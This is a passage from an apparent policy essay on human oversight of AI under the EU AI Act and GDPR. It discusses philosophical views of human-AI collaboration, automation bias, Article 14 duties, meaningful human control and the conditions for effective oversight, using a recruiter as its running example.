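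In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argue, by contrast, that a device can be part of its user's mind. Brie Gertler divides their argument into two parts. The first is about processing, and holds that a calculator someone always carries and consistently uses may be part of her cognitive system. The second is about beliefs, and relies on the case of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes in a notebook what other people would memorise. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for others, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked.

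Clark and Chalmers don't think that everything we consult is part of our minds. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can use it easily, and trusts what it says without checking. The last condition is hard to reconcile with human oversight. If a recruiter checks every score, the system is still an external device. It becomes a much better candidate for part of her mind once she stops checking, which is also when a regulator would worry. Otto also wrote the entries in his notebook himself, whereas an adaptive system can change its entries without the user's approval.

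In *Keeping the collectivity in mind?* (Collins, Clark and Shrager, 2008), the sociologist Harry Collins objected that the relationship between a self and its material supports is not symmetrical. Clark agreed, but thought that a combination of unequal parts could still explain the self. For legal purposes, Collins's position is stronger because only the person can be wronged.

The theory of the extended mind is most convincing for the paralysed woman who speaks through an AI system. If the system is part of her mind, switching it off seems more like injuring her than cancelling a service, and the law might give her a right to keep it running. Applied to the recruiter, the same theory would imply that her employer owns part of her mind and that the provider can update that part. It would also imply that when she oversees the system, she is overseeing only herself.

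### The case against "collaboration"

Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, argues that describing AI use as collaboration takes credit away from people. With ordinary software, it is fairly clear who did what. Programmers at Adobe are paid for building Photoshop, and designers are paid for what they make with it. AI adds a third group, the people who label the examples from which systems learn. Many work in poorer countries for very low wages, including Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour labelling data for ChatGPT's toxicity filters. Sarkar argues that a user who "collaborates" with AI is really working with these people at a distance. He would rather call AI a tool, since nobody says that a carpenter collaborates with a hammer.

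Sarkar's point about labour is important, but it doesn't favour "tool" as much as he thinks, because calling AI a tool doesn't remind people of data labellers either. He also argues that AI doesn't behave like a human collaborator in all important respects, partly because language models learned from text alone. He expected that to change, and newer models also learn from images and sound. In any case, collaborators can differ in important respects, as a shepherd and a sheepdog do.

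Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) go further in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, arguing that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentional action or moral responsibility. They describe machines instead as heteronomous, meaning that someone else sets their ends. A machine may have considerable freedom over means, but at least one person has chosen what it is for, and that person's interests may differ from the user's. At work, for example, the AI "co-worker" usually belongs to the employer.

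This describes the recruiter's position well. She might tell the assistant, as she would a colleague, that she finds a manager's hiring criteria unfair. A colleague could keep the remark to himself or take her side. The assistant cannot take sides, and it stores the remark on a system her employer pays for. Calling the assistant a teammate makes her less likely to think of this.

The same language can also hide who is responsible. If "the team" rejected an applicant, the employer can point to the software, the provider can point to the recruiter's right to overrule it, and the recruiter can say that she followed its advice. The AI Act rules out blaming the software, since providers and deployers are people or organisations, but it is less helpful when they blame one another.

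Some researchers use "collaboration" in a more modest sense. For Grosz and Kraus (1996), who designed plans for teams of people and computers, it is coordinated activity in which participants work jointly towards a shared goal. An engineer can use this definition without suggesting that the computer deserves credit or blame. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* argues that actions which are each acceptable can combine to produce a bad result, which is a good reason to study the person and the AI as a unit. For example, the assistant might reasonably give a candidate 68 points because of a gap in her employment, and add a note that it is uncertain about the score. The recruiter, who has 300 applications, might reasonably open only those above 70, so nobody reads the note.

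A regulator should examine how a person and an AI system work together without treating the system as sharing responsibility. Accident investigators already consider a car's driver and brakes together without holding the brakes legally liable.

### Norms that come with a role

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that what we should expect of an AI system depends on its role, much as we expect different things from a friend and a bank clerk. They imagine a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has no one to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life and suggests that he look for support elsewhere. This reply might be acceptable from a maths tutor but would be a serious failure from a mental health screener.

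Earp and colleagues classify relationships by four cooperative functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. A boss may give an employee orders but not the reverse, because hierarchy is part of their relationship. They don't assume that such norms apply unchanged to AI, which probably has no conscious experience and doesn't get tired. They also call human-AI relationships "layered", because the provider shapes what happens between the user and the system. This answers much of the objection from Evans and colleagues. A system can have a tutor's role without being anybody's equal, and the company that sells it as a tutor is responsible for making it behave like a decent one.

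The choice of role already has legal effects. Earp and colleagues point out that liability law treats products and services differently, and that American courts may treat AI output differently depending on whether they compare the system to a search engine or to a content creator. A legislator who took their view further could write duties for each role, such as requiring an AI tutor to leave the student some of the work and an AI companion to avoid exploiting loneliness.

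The AI Act's concept of intended purpose works similarly, since it ties requirements to a use that the provider specifies. But roles change over long use. The recruiter may begin by asking her assistant about accountants and end up asking it whether to apply for her manager's job. It has then become a career adviser, a role that the provider didn't intend and no one assessed it for. Rules based on roles would need to include a way to detect such changes. They would also need to limit what companies may promise, because a provider that advertises a "friend" invites a kind of trust that its product may not deserve.

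### The posthumanist critique

Except for the extended mind, the views so far treat the person and the machine as separate. In *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Krištofík (2026) thinks EU law is wrong to divide them this way. Posthumanism, in the critical sense he uses, questions the assumption that law should be built around a rational, self-determining individual who stands apart from nature and technology. He argues that human-centric AI policy sets this individual against the machine, and that the duty of human oversight assumes a person who can exercise meaningful control. He finds support in the philosopher Luciano Floridi, a member of the EU's own expert group, who called the human-centric approach both "anachronistic" and "trivially true".

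Krištofík proposes an "ontocentric" approach, which treats people, technologies and the environment as parts of one network, each with value of its own. He argues this would protect dignity and autonomy better. Under his reading of Article 14, the AI Act's rule on human oversight, the law would require transparency from developers, continuing monitoring, and an understanding of the system spread across everyone involved in its use. Oversight would no longer depend on one person approving outputs at one moment.

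These proposals are sensible for systems that people use over years. The recruiter can't see that recruiters at other companies are drifting in the same direction, but the provider can. Krištofík also asks who counts as the human in "human-centric". In recruitment, the oversight rules centre on the recruiter, while the applicant, who has more to lose, never uses the system.

But one can accept all of this without accepting his theory of being. A legislator could require continuing monitoring and give applicants a voice while still thinking that people matter and software doesn't. The theory may also make it even harder for an applicant to identify someone who owes her an explanation, because it assigns accountability to the whole network. Krištofík's main evidence to the contrary is a study by Gualdi and Cordella, which he says found that accountability improved when courts made AI part of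 their workflow and stopped treating it as a tool outside legal reasoning. But judges sign their decisions, so the study may show only that integration works where a named person remains responsible.

### Who decides what

These arguments rest on assumptions about how people and AI systems divide their work, and there is now some evidence on this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do and what would count as finished, while execution decisions were about how to do it, such as which files to change.

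On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and the agent took around ten actions per instruction. This pattern is close to Licklider's division of labour and fits the claim by Evans and colleagues that people choose the ends while machines have some freedom over means. However, the agent still made about 30% of the planning decisions, which is a large share if only people are supposed to choose the ends.

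Users who knew more about the task delegated more with each instruction. The AI took about twelve actions per instruction when the user seemed to be an expert, compared with five for novices. Sessions with more knowledgeable users also succeeded more often. By the strictest measure, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, novice sessions succeeded 15% of the time, and sessions at intermediate level or above succeeded 28% to 33%. Handing over execution is therefore not in itself a sign of lost agency, and an expert may delegate more than a novice while having better control.

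These figures have limits. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it relied on a model to assess the decisions, the expertise and much of the success from transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, but that pattern may be more common when things go well. Counting decisions also treats them as equal, although a single choice about how to store customer data can matter more than ten choices about features. The averages compare sessions, so they can't show whether the same person plans less after a year with the agent.

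### Whether the pair does better than either alone

A common argument for keeping people involved is that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two on decision tasks, and did better on tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

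Suppose, for example, that the recruiter and her assistant each decide whether to advance or reject 100 applicants. Alone, she gets 75 right and the assistant gets 90. Working together, she overrules it 20 times, correcting a mistake in 5 cases and introducing one in the other 15. The pair gets 80 right, which is more than she would get alone but fewer than the assistant would. Having the final say would let her improve the results only if she could tell which of the assistant's decisions to distrust.

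The experiments predate today's agents, so they are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. But a better model doesn't automatically make a better human-AI pair. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group without them. Participants often left out important details, and they didn't always accept a correct suggestion. Those models are also out of date, but a better model can still fail when a user leaves out her main symptom.

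*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) criticises how researchers evaluate such teams in medicine. Most studies measure trust, reliance, acceptance and performance, and assume the user either accepts or rejects an output, such as a yes-or-no diagnosis. This misses much of what a professional might gain. The recruiter could disagree with a score and still use the assistant's reasons to think of a good interview question. It also misses what she might lose, because an afternoon's experiment can't show whether she still notices good applicants a year later.

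This doesn't show whether the recruiter and the assistant are partners, since people can collaborate badly, but it does weaken one argument for human oversight. If the assistant is more accurate alone, adding a recruiter who overrules it at the wrong moments will harm applicants, even if she is trying to protect them. There may be other reasons to keep her, such as making a person accountable to applicants for the decision. But if lawmakers rely on her to catch mistakes, they have to require more of her than having the power to overrule the assistant.

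## What the law requires of human oversight

The AI Act requires more than the power to overrule an AI system. Article 14 covers human oversight, in which a person monitors a running AI system and can intervene to reduce risk, and it lists five things this person must be able to do. However, the article only obliges the provider to make oversight possible. The recruiter and her employer largely decide whether she actually oversees anything.

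### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, in the current text published by the European Commission, providers must design and develop high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during the whole period of use. That period includes all eighteen months the recruiter spends with her assistant, so oversight that works only on the first day isn't enough. But providers do most of their design and development before she sees the product.

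Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In recruitment these are mainly risks to applicants, such as discrimination. Oversight is not meant to protect the recruiter's own skill and judgement, although it can't work without them. The paragraph also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that a provider could have expected. This might help when people work with a system for a long time. If the instructions tell recruiters to read a sample of the rejected CVs, and the provider knows that most recruiters stop doing so after a few months, it arguably has to design for those who stop. No court can have ruled on this yet, since the duty starts only in December 2027.

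Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the risks, the context and how autonomously the system operates. The provider can build a measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out, and either may be enough. For example, the provider could hide each score until the recruiter has entered her own, or recommend in the manual that a colleague re-read one rejected application in twenty. Either way, the provider has to identify the measure before release, when it knows least about how the recruiter will work in her second year.

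Paragraph 4 lists the five abilities. The provider must supply the system so that the people who oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to exercise them.

Point (a) covers understanding what the system can and can't do, and monitoring it for anomalies. In January 2028, a training session and an accurate page on the assistant's weaknesses might be enough. In the tenth month, when the shortlist shrinks from ten names to five, the recruiter needs to know whether the provider has changed something or the applicants have got worse. Some faults would not show in individual scores. If the assistant marked women down by two points on average, she would need statistics on many applicants to notice.

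Under point (b), she must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. A warning above the shortlist might keep her aware of it for a few weeks, until she stops noticing the warning. She may also know that she trusts the scores too much and still open only the shortlist because she doesn't have time to read all 300 applications.

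Point (c) requires that she can interpret the output correctly. A score of 68 could mean a 68% chance of doing well in the job, a better match than 68% of the other applicants, or a total of points for various qualifications. She also needs to know when the meaning changes. After a switch to a newer model, a 68 in November may be a weaker recommendation than a 68 in March.

The override button serves point (d), which requires that the overseer be able to disregard or reverse any output, or decide not to use the system at all. This ability is the easiest for an auditor to check, because he can press the button. But to overrule a score sensibly, the overseer needs her own opinion of the applicant, which the provider can't supply.

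Finally, point (e) calls for a "stop" button or a similar way to halt the system safely. Stopping a program that only ranks applicants is trivial. The button matters more if the provider has turned the assistant into an agent that writes to applicants, but the agent may have sent two hundred rejections before the person overseeing it presses the button. Holding every rejection for a day before sending it would make the button much more useful.

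Paragraph 5 of Article 14 shows that legislators could have gone further. It covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, and not the recruiter's system. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. This is a strict form of what engineers call a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the output takes effect, whether or not they really check it. Article 14 doesn't require even one confirmation for recruitment.

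So if the recruiter goes from the autumn to the following June without overruling a score, that alone doesn't breach Article 14. This is reasonable because a provider with thousands of customers can't supervise their staff, and a provider held liable for her attention would probably start monitoring her eye movements. Her employer is in a better position to make sure she does the job.

### What the employer must do

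Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that delayed the high-risk duties, did not amend this article.

For the recruiter, competence presumably means she can judge applicants as well as operate the software. Authority means she can reverse a score without asking permission, and support must include time. An employer that gives her one afternoon to review 300 applications arguably breaks Article 26(2), however good the override button is. That article therefore comes closer than Article 14 to requiring that somebody can catch mistakes.

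The paragraph is less clear about when she must have this competence. In January 2028 she had been reading CVs for years, so she was an excellent choice for the role. The sensible interpretation is that she must stay competent for as long as she has the role, because oversight by someone who is no longer competent protects nobody. But an employer could apply the requirement only when appointing her, and the paragraph doesn't require it to test her again.

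Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, whether high-risk or not. Originally, providers and deployers had to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, as far as they could. The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), instead requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", taking into account people's knowledge and experience, the context of use and those affected by it. It adds that they don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" in any one person. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, not of result. An employer that offers a decent course probably complies even if a recruiter learns nothing from it.

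The European Parliament and Council justified the change to Article 4 by saying that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. This is a fair point for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu. The change has little effect on a recruiter who uses a high-risk system, because Article 26(2) will still require the people overseeing such systems to have the necessary competence. It matters more for people whose work with AI is not high-risk, since Article 4 was the main rule in the Act about their competence.

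AI literacy is knowledge about AI. A recruiter might be able to explain exactly how a language model produces a score and still be out of practice at recognising a good accountant with an odd career history.

### Being aware of a bias is not the same as avoiding it

The most detailed study of the rule on automation bias is *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025). As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. They found no explanation for this choice in the Act's legislative history.

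They did find that the European Parliament had once been more specific. In an opinion they quote, Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement and then "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". The final recitals omit this warning. So some legislators had considered how working with AI changes a person, but the binding text mentions only an overseer's awareness of the tendency to over-rely on AI.

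Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat point (b) as a duty to display a notice. Awareness is also too narrow a goal, because some of the best remedies don't involve it. Giving the recruiter fewer applications per day could reduce automation bias without teaching her anything about it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law already requires more, since paragraph 1 requires oversight to be "effective", and nobody can know whether a warning is effective without checking. On their reading, providers must take measures that make the bias less likely.

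This reading fits the article well, but a provider's lawyer would argue that point (b) requires only awareness of the risk, not a reduction in it. Paragraph 2 calls for oversight to "prevent or minimise" risks, so the legislators could have used similar wording in point (b) if they had wanted to require a reduction there.

A provider worried about fines might also go too far, attaching so many caveats to every score that the recruiter starts rejecting good advice. The provider would look careful while the employer and the applicants suffered from her mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the focus on automation bias may reflect a decision to tolerate human error as long as power doesn't shift to the machine. That decision would still leave applicants harmed when she wrongly rejects them against the assistant's advice.

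Another problem is that Article 14 gives the duty only to the provider. Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty, screen design and whether people have to answer for the outcome. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the employer controls most of the rest. If the head of HR doubles the recruiter's vacancies, the software company can't do much about it. Yet Article 26(2), which covers the employer as deployer, doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the two articles together, so that "necessary" training and support include whatever the deployer can do to make its staff aware of the bias. They consider this interpretation plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

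Enforcement would be difficult under either interpretation. Awareness is a state of mind, which courts often have to establish, but usually with more evidence. A single bad shortlist doesn't prove automation bias, because the recruiter might have read every CV and made a mistake. Psychologists normally demonstrate the bias in experiments with many decisions, and re-enacting eighteen months of recruitment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts would have to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, including the time stamps. If the recruiter confirmed forty rejections in two minutes, an expert could reasonably conclude that she hadn't read them.

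Even then, someone would need to know what she should have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with an example from Langer and colleagues, in which the provider of a recruitment system promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's 40%, so the result fails the provider's test. But the employer may still conclude that the process was fair, and one more woman on the list would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law depends more on context than on such thresholds, and the overseer has to consider that law whatever measure the provider chose. If nobody can say which shortlist an unbiased recruiter would have approved, it is very hard to show that automation bias led this recruiter to approve the wrong one.

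The difficulty is smaller when there is a right answer. The employer could mix in a few invented applications that experienced recruiters have already agreed on, and see whether she notices a wrong score. Article 14 doesn't require this.

Laux and Ruschemeier's remedy is to have the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research. These standards are technical documents, and providers that follow them are presumed to comply with the Act. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with what psychologists learn about people who work with AI, and nobody would need to amend the law each time. There is still time to do this, because only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the last update of the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025). But the research is unsettled, as Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge, so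 a provider could probably find a study to support whatever it was already doing.

### When a human decision counts as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives applicants rights. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without any human intervention as an example of what the article covers.

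The word "solely" seems to let an employer avoid the rule easily by having someone click "confirm". The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this can be true even if a person at the lender has real power to decide differently.

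They conclude that a company can meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still make automated decisions under Article 22. The recruiter's case shows how this could happen gradually. As long as she reads every CV, a person decides each rejection. Once she opens only the shortlist, applicants below the threshold are rejected because of a score that nobody questioned. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, those rejections are arguably automated, although the software and the override button have not changed. The change in what she does therefore matters under Article 22 but not under Article 14, which concerns what the provider has enabled her to do.

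This makes Article 22 better suited to long use, but it still has serious limits. SCHUFA was about a score that one company produced and another used, and the Court was partly concerned that this split would otherwise leave borrowers unprotected. An employer with its own screening software could argue that its case is different. It is also hard to prove that a decision was automated. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to establish that a human really made a decision, and a rejected applicant can't see which CVs the recruiter opened. Even if the applicant shows that the decision was automated, the employer may be able to rely on the contract or consent exception. The applicant can then demand human intervention, but the person who intervenes might be the same recruiter, with the same habits.

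The EU is revising the GDPR but has not changed Article 22 so far. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Member states agreed their negotiating position on the reform on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position is not law, and the European Parliament still had to adopt its own before negotiating a final text with the Council, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

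The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten its rules on solely automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If a recruiter confirms a page of automated rejections without reading them, those decisions would probably still count as solely automated. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act makes explicit a standard that EU lawyers have to infer from the word "solely" and a judgment about credit scores.

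The British test is clearer than the EU's, but the statute doesn't define "meaningful". Ministers can issue regulations on the subject. British law also restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement less than EU law does. An EU employer can make them only under one of the three exceptions. A British employer can generally make them as long as it informs applicants and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The strictest British limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health.

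### Adding a person does not remove the duties

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a provider cannot avoid Article 14 by promising that a human will always make the final decision. Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and a recruitment tool has the same purpose when a recruiter works alongside it. The Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Providers of high-risk systems must make human oversight possible, so that oversight can't also be a reason to treat a system as low-risk.

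A human in the loop is not enough to exempt a system from the high-risk rules, and rightly so. If it were, a provider could avoid the duty to support oversight by claiming that oversight was already taking place.

The Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, mainly those that do narrow procedural or preparatory work. Human involvement can help show that a system's task is that limited. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a legal blog post on the draft, gives examples from recruitment. Software that extracts information from CVs or schedules interviews can be exempt. A program that writes a job advert from a recruiter's list of required skills may be exempt, but not if it chooses the skills itself. The European Commission also treats connected components as one system, so the provider of a recruitment agent couldn't avoid the rules by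 splitting it into a reader, a scorer and a mailer.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap here because providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify for an exemption, and the criteria don't include automation bias. One exemption covers systems that compare a person's earlier decisions with her usual pattern and are not meant to replace or influence her assessment without proper human review. She may defer to such a system anyway. Once the provider has classified it as exempt, Article 14 no longer applies, and neither does its duty to warn her about this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier would require providers to check for automation bias before claiming an exemption.

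The exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people. According to Data Protection Report, a tool that analysed how a recruiter's decisions departed from earlier patterns, in light of her personal characteristics, would count as profiling and so be high-risk. An employer that bought such a tool to check whether she was still paying attention might therefore have to arrange human oversight of that tool too.

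Legal 500 reported on 20 November 2026 that the Commission had not yet adopted the guidelines. Even if the Commission adopts them, they will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

### Who is left out

Article 14 doesn't cover most people who work with AI. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III is exhaustive, and Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A programmer who lets an agent choose the structure of a database, or a journalist who has stopped writing her own first drafts, may depend on AI far more than the recruiter does. Article 4 requires their employers to support their AI literacy, but the employers don't have to assign a competent overseer, and the provider doesn't have to enable any of the five abilities.

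General-purpose assistants are a borderline case. Suppose the recruiter ignores the official software and pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot. Under the draft guidelines, the chatbot could be high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude such uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed satisfied HR managers. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may be hard to rebut. If the Commission keeps this passage, Article 14 could apply to many more users, but providers could respond by clearly excluding recruitment everywhere, leaving the recruiter to break the rules on her own.

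People who use an assistant privately have less protection. For the man whose taste drifted to thrillers, there is no deployer, and recommending novels is not a high-risk use. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and the Act's ban on manipulative techniques covers some extreme cases, but neither rule gives him a way to monitor how the suggestions have changed over two years.

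The paralysed woman who speaks through an AI system shows that the gap does not depend only on the risk class. Her system might be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and its provider would then have to design it for effective oversight. But paragraph 4 covers what the provider must supply to a deployer for the people assigned to oversee the system. If she uses it privately at home, there is no deployer, and nobody has assigned her or anyone else to oversee it.

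Leaving private life alone is defensible, because requiring a trained overseer for a man's choice of novels would be absurd and rather insulting. But several of the abilities in paragraph 4 would be useful to him even without a supervisor. He could benefit from knowing what the assistant is good at, what its suggestions are based on and when they have changed. Only the provider would need to do anything, and it already keeps most of the information.

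## When oversight is effective, and how it changes with experience

Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but it doesn't specify how many of a system's mistakes an overseer has to catch. Without some standard, nobody can tell whether the recruiter still oversees her assistant effectively after eighteen months. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several standards. Experiments suggest that people often fall well short of them, although some data on experienced programmers can be read more hopefully.

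### Being in the loop and overseeing

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify a person's role in a decision process by what would happen if she did nothing. She is "in the loop" if the process can't produce a decision without her, and "on the loop" if the system produces decisions by default but she can stop or change them. The recruiter is in the loop if her AI assistant sends no rejection until she clicks "confirm", and on the loop if it sends all rejections at six o'clock unless she objects.

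The two arrangements can look almost the same on a screen. At level 5 of a well-known scale of automation, which Baum and Laux discuss, the computer acts only if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless she vetoes the action within a limited time. If the recruiter is ill for a week, no rejections go out at level 5, but all of them do at level 6.

Neither position is enough for oversight. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. A recruiter who confirms forty rejections without reading them is not overseeing the system, even though each rejection needs her approval. A colleague who reads a sample of rejections every Friday and can have the settings changed may well be an overseer, although he doesn't approve individual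 decisions. His review comes too late for the applicants in the sample, but it can help later ones. Baum and Laux also count as an overseer someone who sets limits in advance, such as forbidding the assistant to reject anyone with a certain accounting qualification, and revises them in light of the results.

They conclude that overseeing always means being on the loop. This sounds odd for someone like the recruiter, who both makes decisions with the assistant and has to check it. They accept that one person can do both jobs, but warn of a conflict, because she is then checking a process she is part of. Every score she questions also delays a hire her manager is waiting for.

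Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the loop metaphor. A remotely operated robot does involve a loop, since information flows from the sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the motors, but when a hiring decision goes out to an applicant, usually nothing comes back. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because companies can use it to reassure people without saying what the human does. They advise readers to ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. This is good advice, and the distinction between gates and switches is a useful start on an answer, because it at least establishes what happens when the person does nothing.

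### Meaningful human control

The demand for "meaningful human control" arose in the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed on the phrase before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a person can be in the loop without having meaningful control, and borrow the example of someone whose whole task is to push a button when a light goes on. Her action affects what happens, but she has no information that would let her act otherwise.

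They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if either were different. They illustrate a failure with software that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos. It gave the right answers, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A recruitment assistant could fail in the same way if most of the good accountants in its training data had attended a few expensive universities. Its shortlists would look sensible, but it would overlook good accountants who had studied elsewhere.

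The tracing condition, as quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, requires that a system's actions be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs or interacts with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracing with a drunk driver, who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. They also discuss a pilot, who should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. Since he can't inspect everything, responsibility for a crash may be traced past him to an engineer or a designer.

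*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking concerns how well a machine's behaviour fits its controller's reasons, whereas classic engineering theories of control emphasise the causal link between controller and machine. Tracking therefore does not require anyone to operate the system. A system could be under meaningful control with nobody watching it, and could lack that control even if somebody approves every output. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful control may still pursue bad goals, and that it may track the reasons of a designer or legislator instead of the user's.

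Both conditions can fail over a long period of use. If the recruiter's company decides after a year to hire more people who have changed careers, and the assistant still prefers unbroken careers, it no longer tracks the company's reasons, although it works exactly as before. Tracing becomes difficult when checking declines gradually. The drunk driver made a choice on a particular evening, but the recruiter opened slightly fewer CVs each week and may never have decided to stop checking. If the head of HR doubled her vacancies in the meantime, he is partly responsible.

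### The four conditions of effective oversight

Tracking and tracing apply to the whole arrangement of people and machines, whereas *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the individual overseer. It assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risks, and argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

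- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her no such power, and neither does an override that everyone ignores.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
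- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risks, while giving suitable weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions may have the power, knowledge and self-control to correct the rankings, and use them to push down applicants of colour.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, if the recruiter had no way of noticing a mistake, she wasn't responsible for catching it, and her employer can't fairly blame her for it. Tracing then helps determine whether anyone is responsible for putting her in that position.

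Sterz and colleagues don't count competence as a fifth condition, but they think that a competent person is more likely to have epistemic access and self-control and to use her power well, and that an incompetent one is unlikely to be effective at all. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given job, which a regulator would soon have to decide. There is also a risk of explaining every failure afterwards by saying that some condition must have been missing, so the four conditions are better for diagnosing what went wrong with an overseer than for predicting how many errors she will catch.

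The conditions also seem to affect one another. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those with one. These feelings may differ from what the participants knew or could do. But an overseer who feels that the outcome has little to do with her has less reason to keep looking for problems.

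### What can fail while the system stays the same

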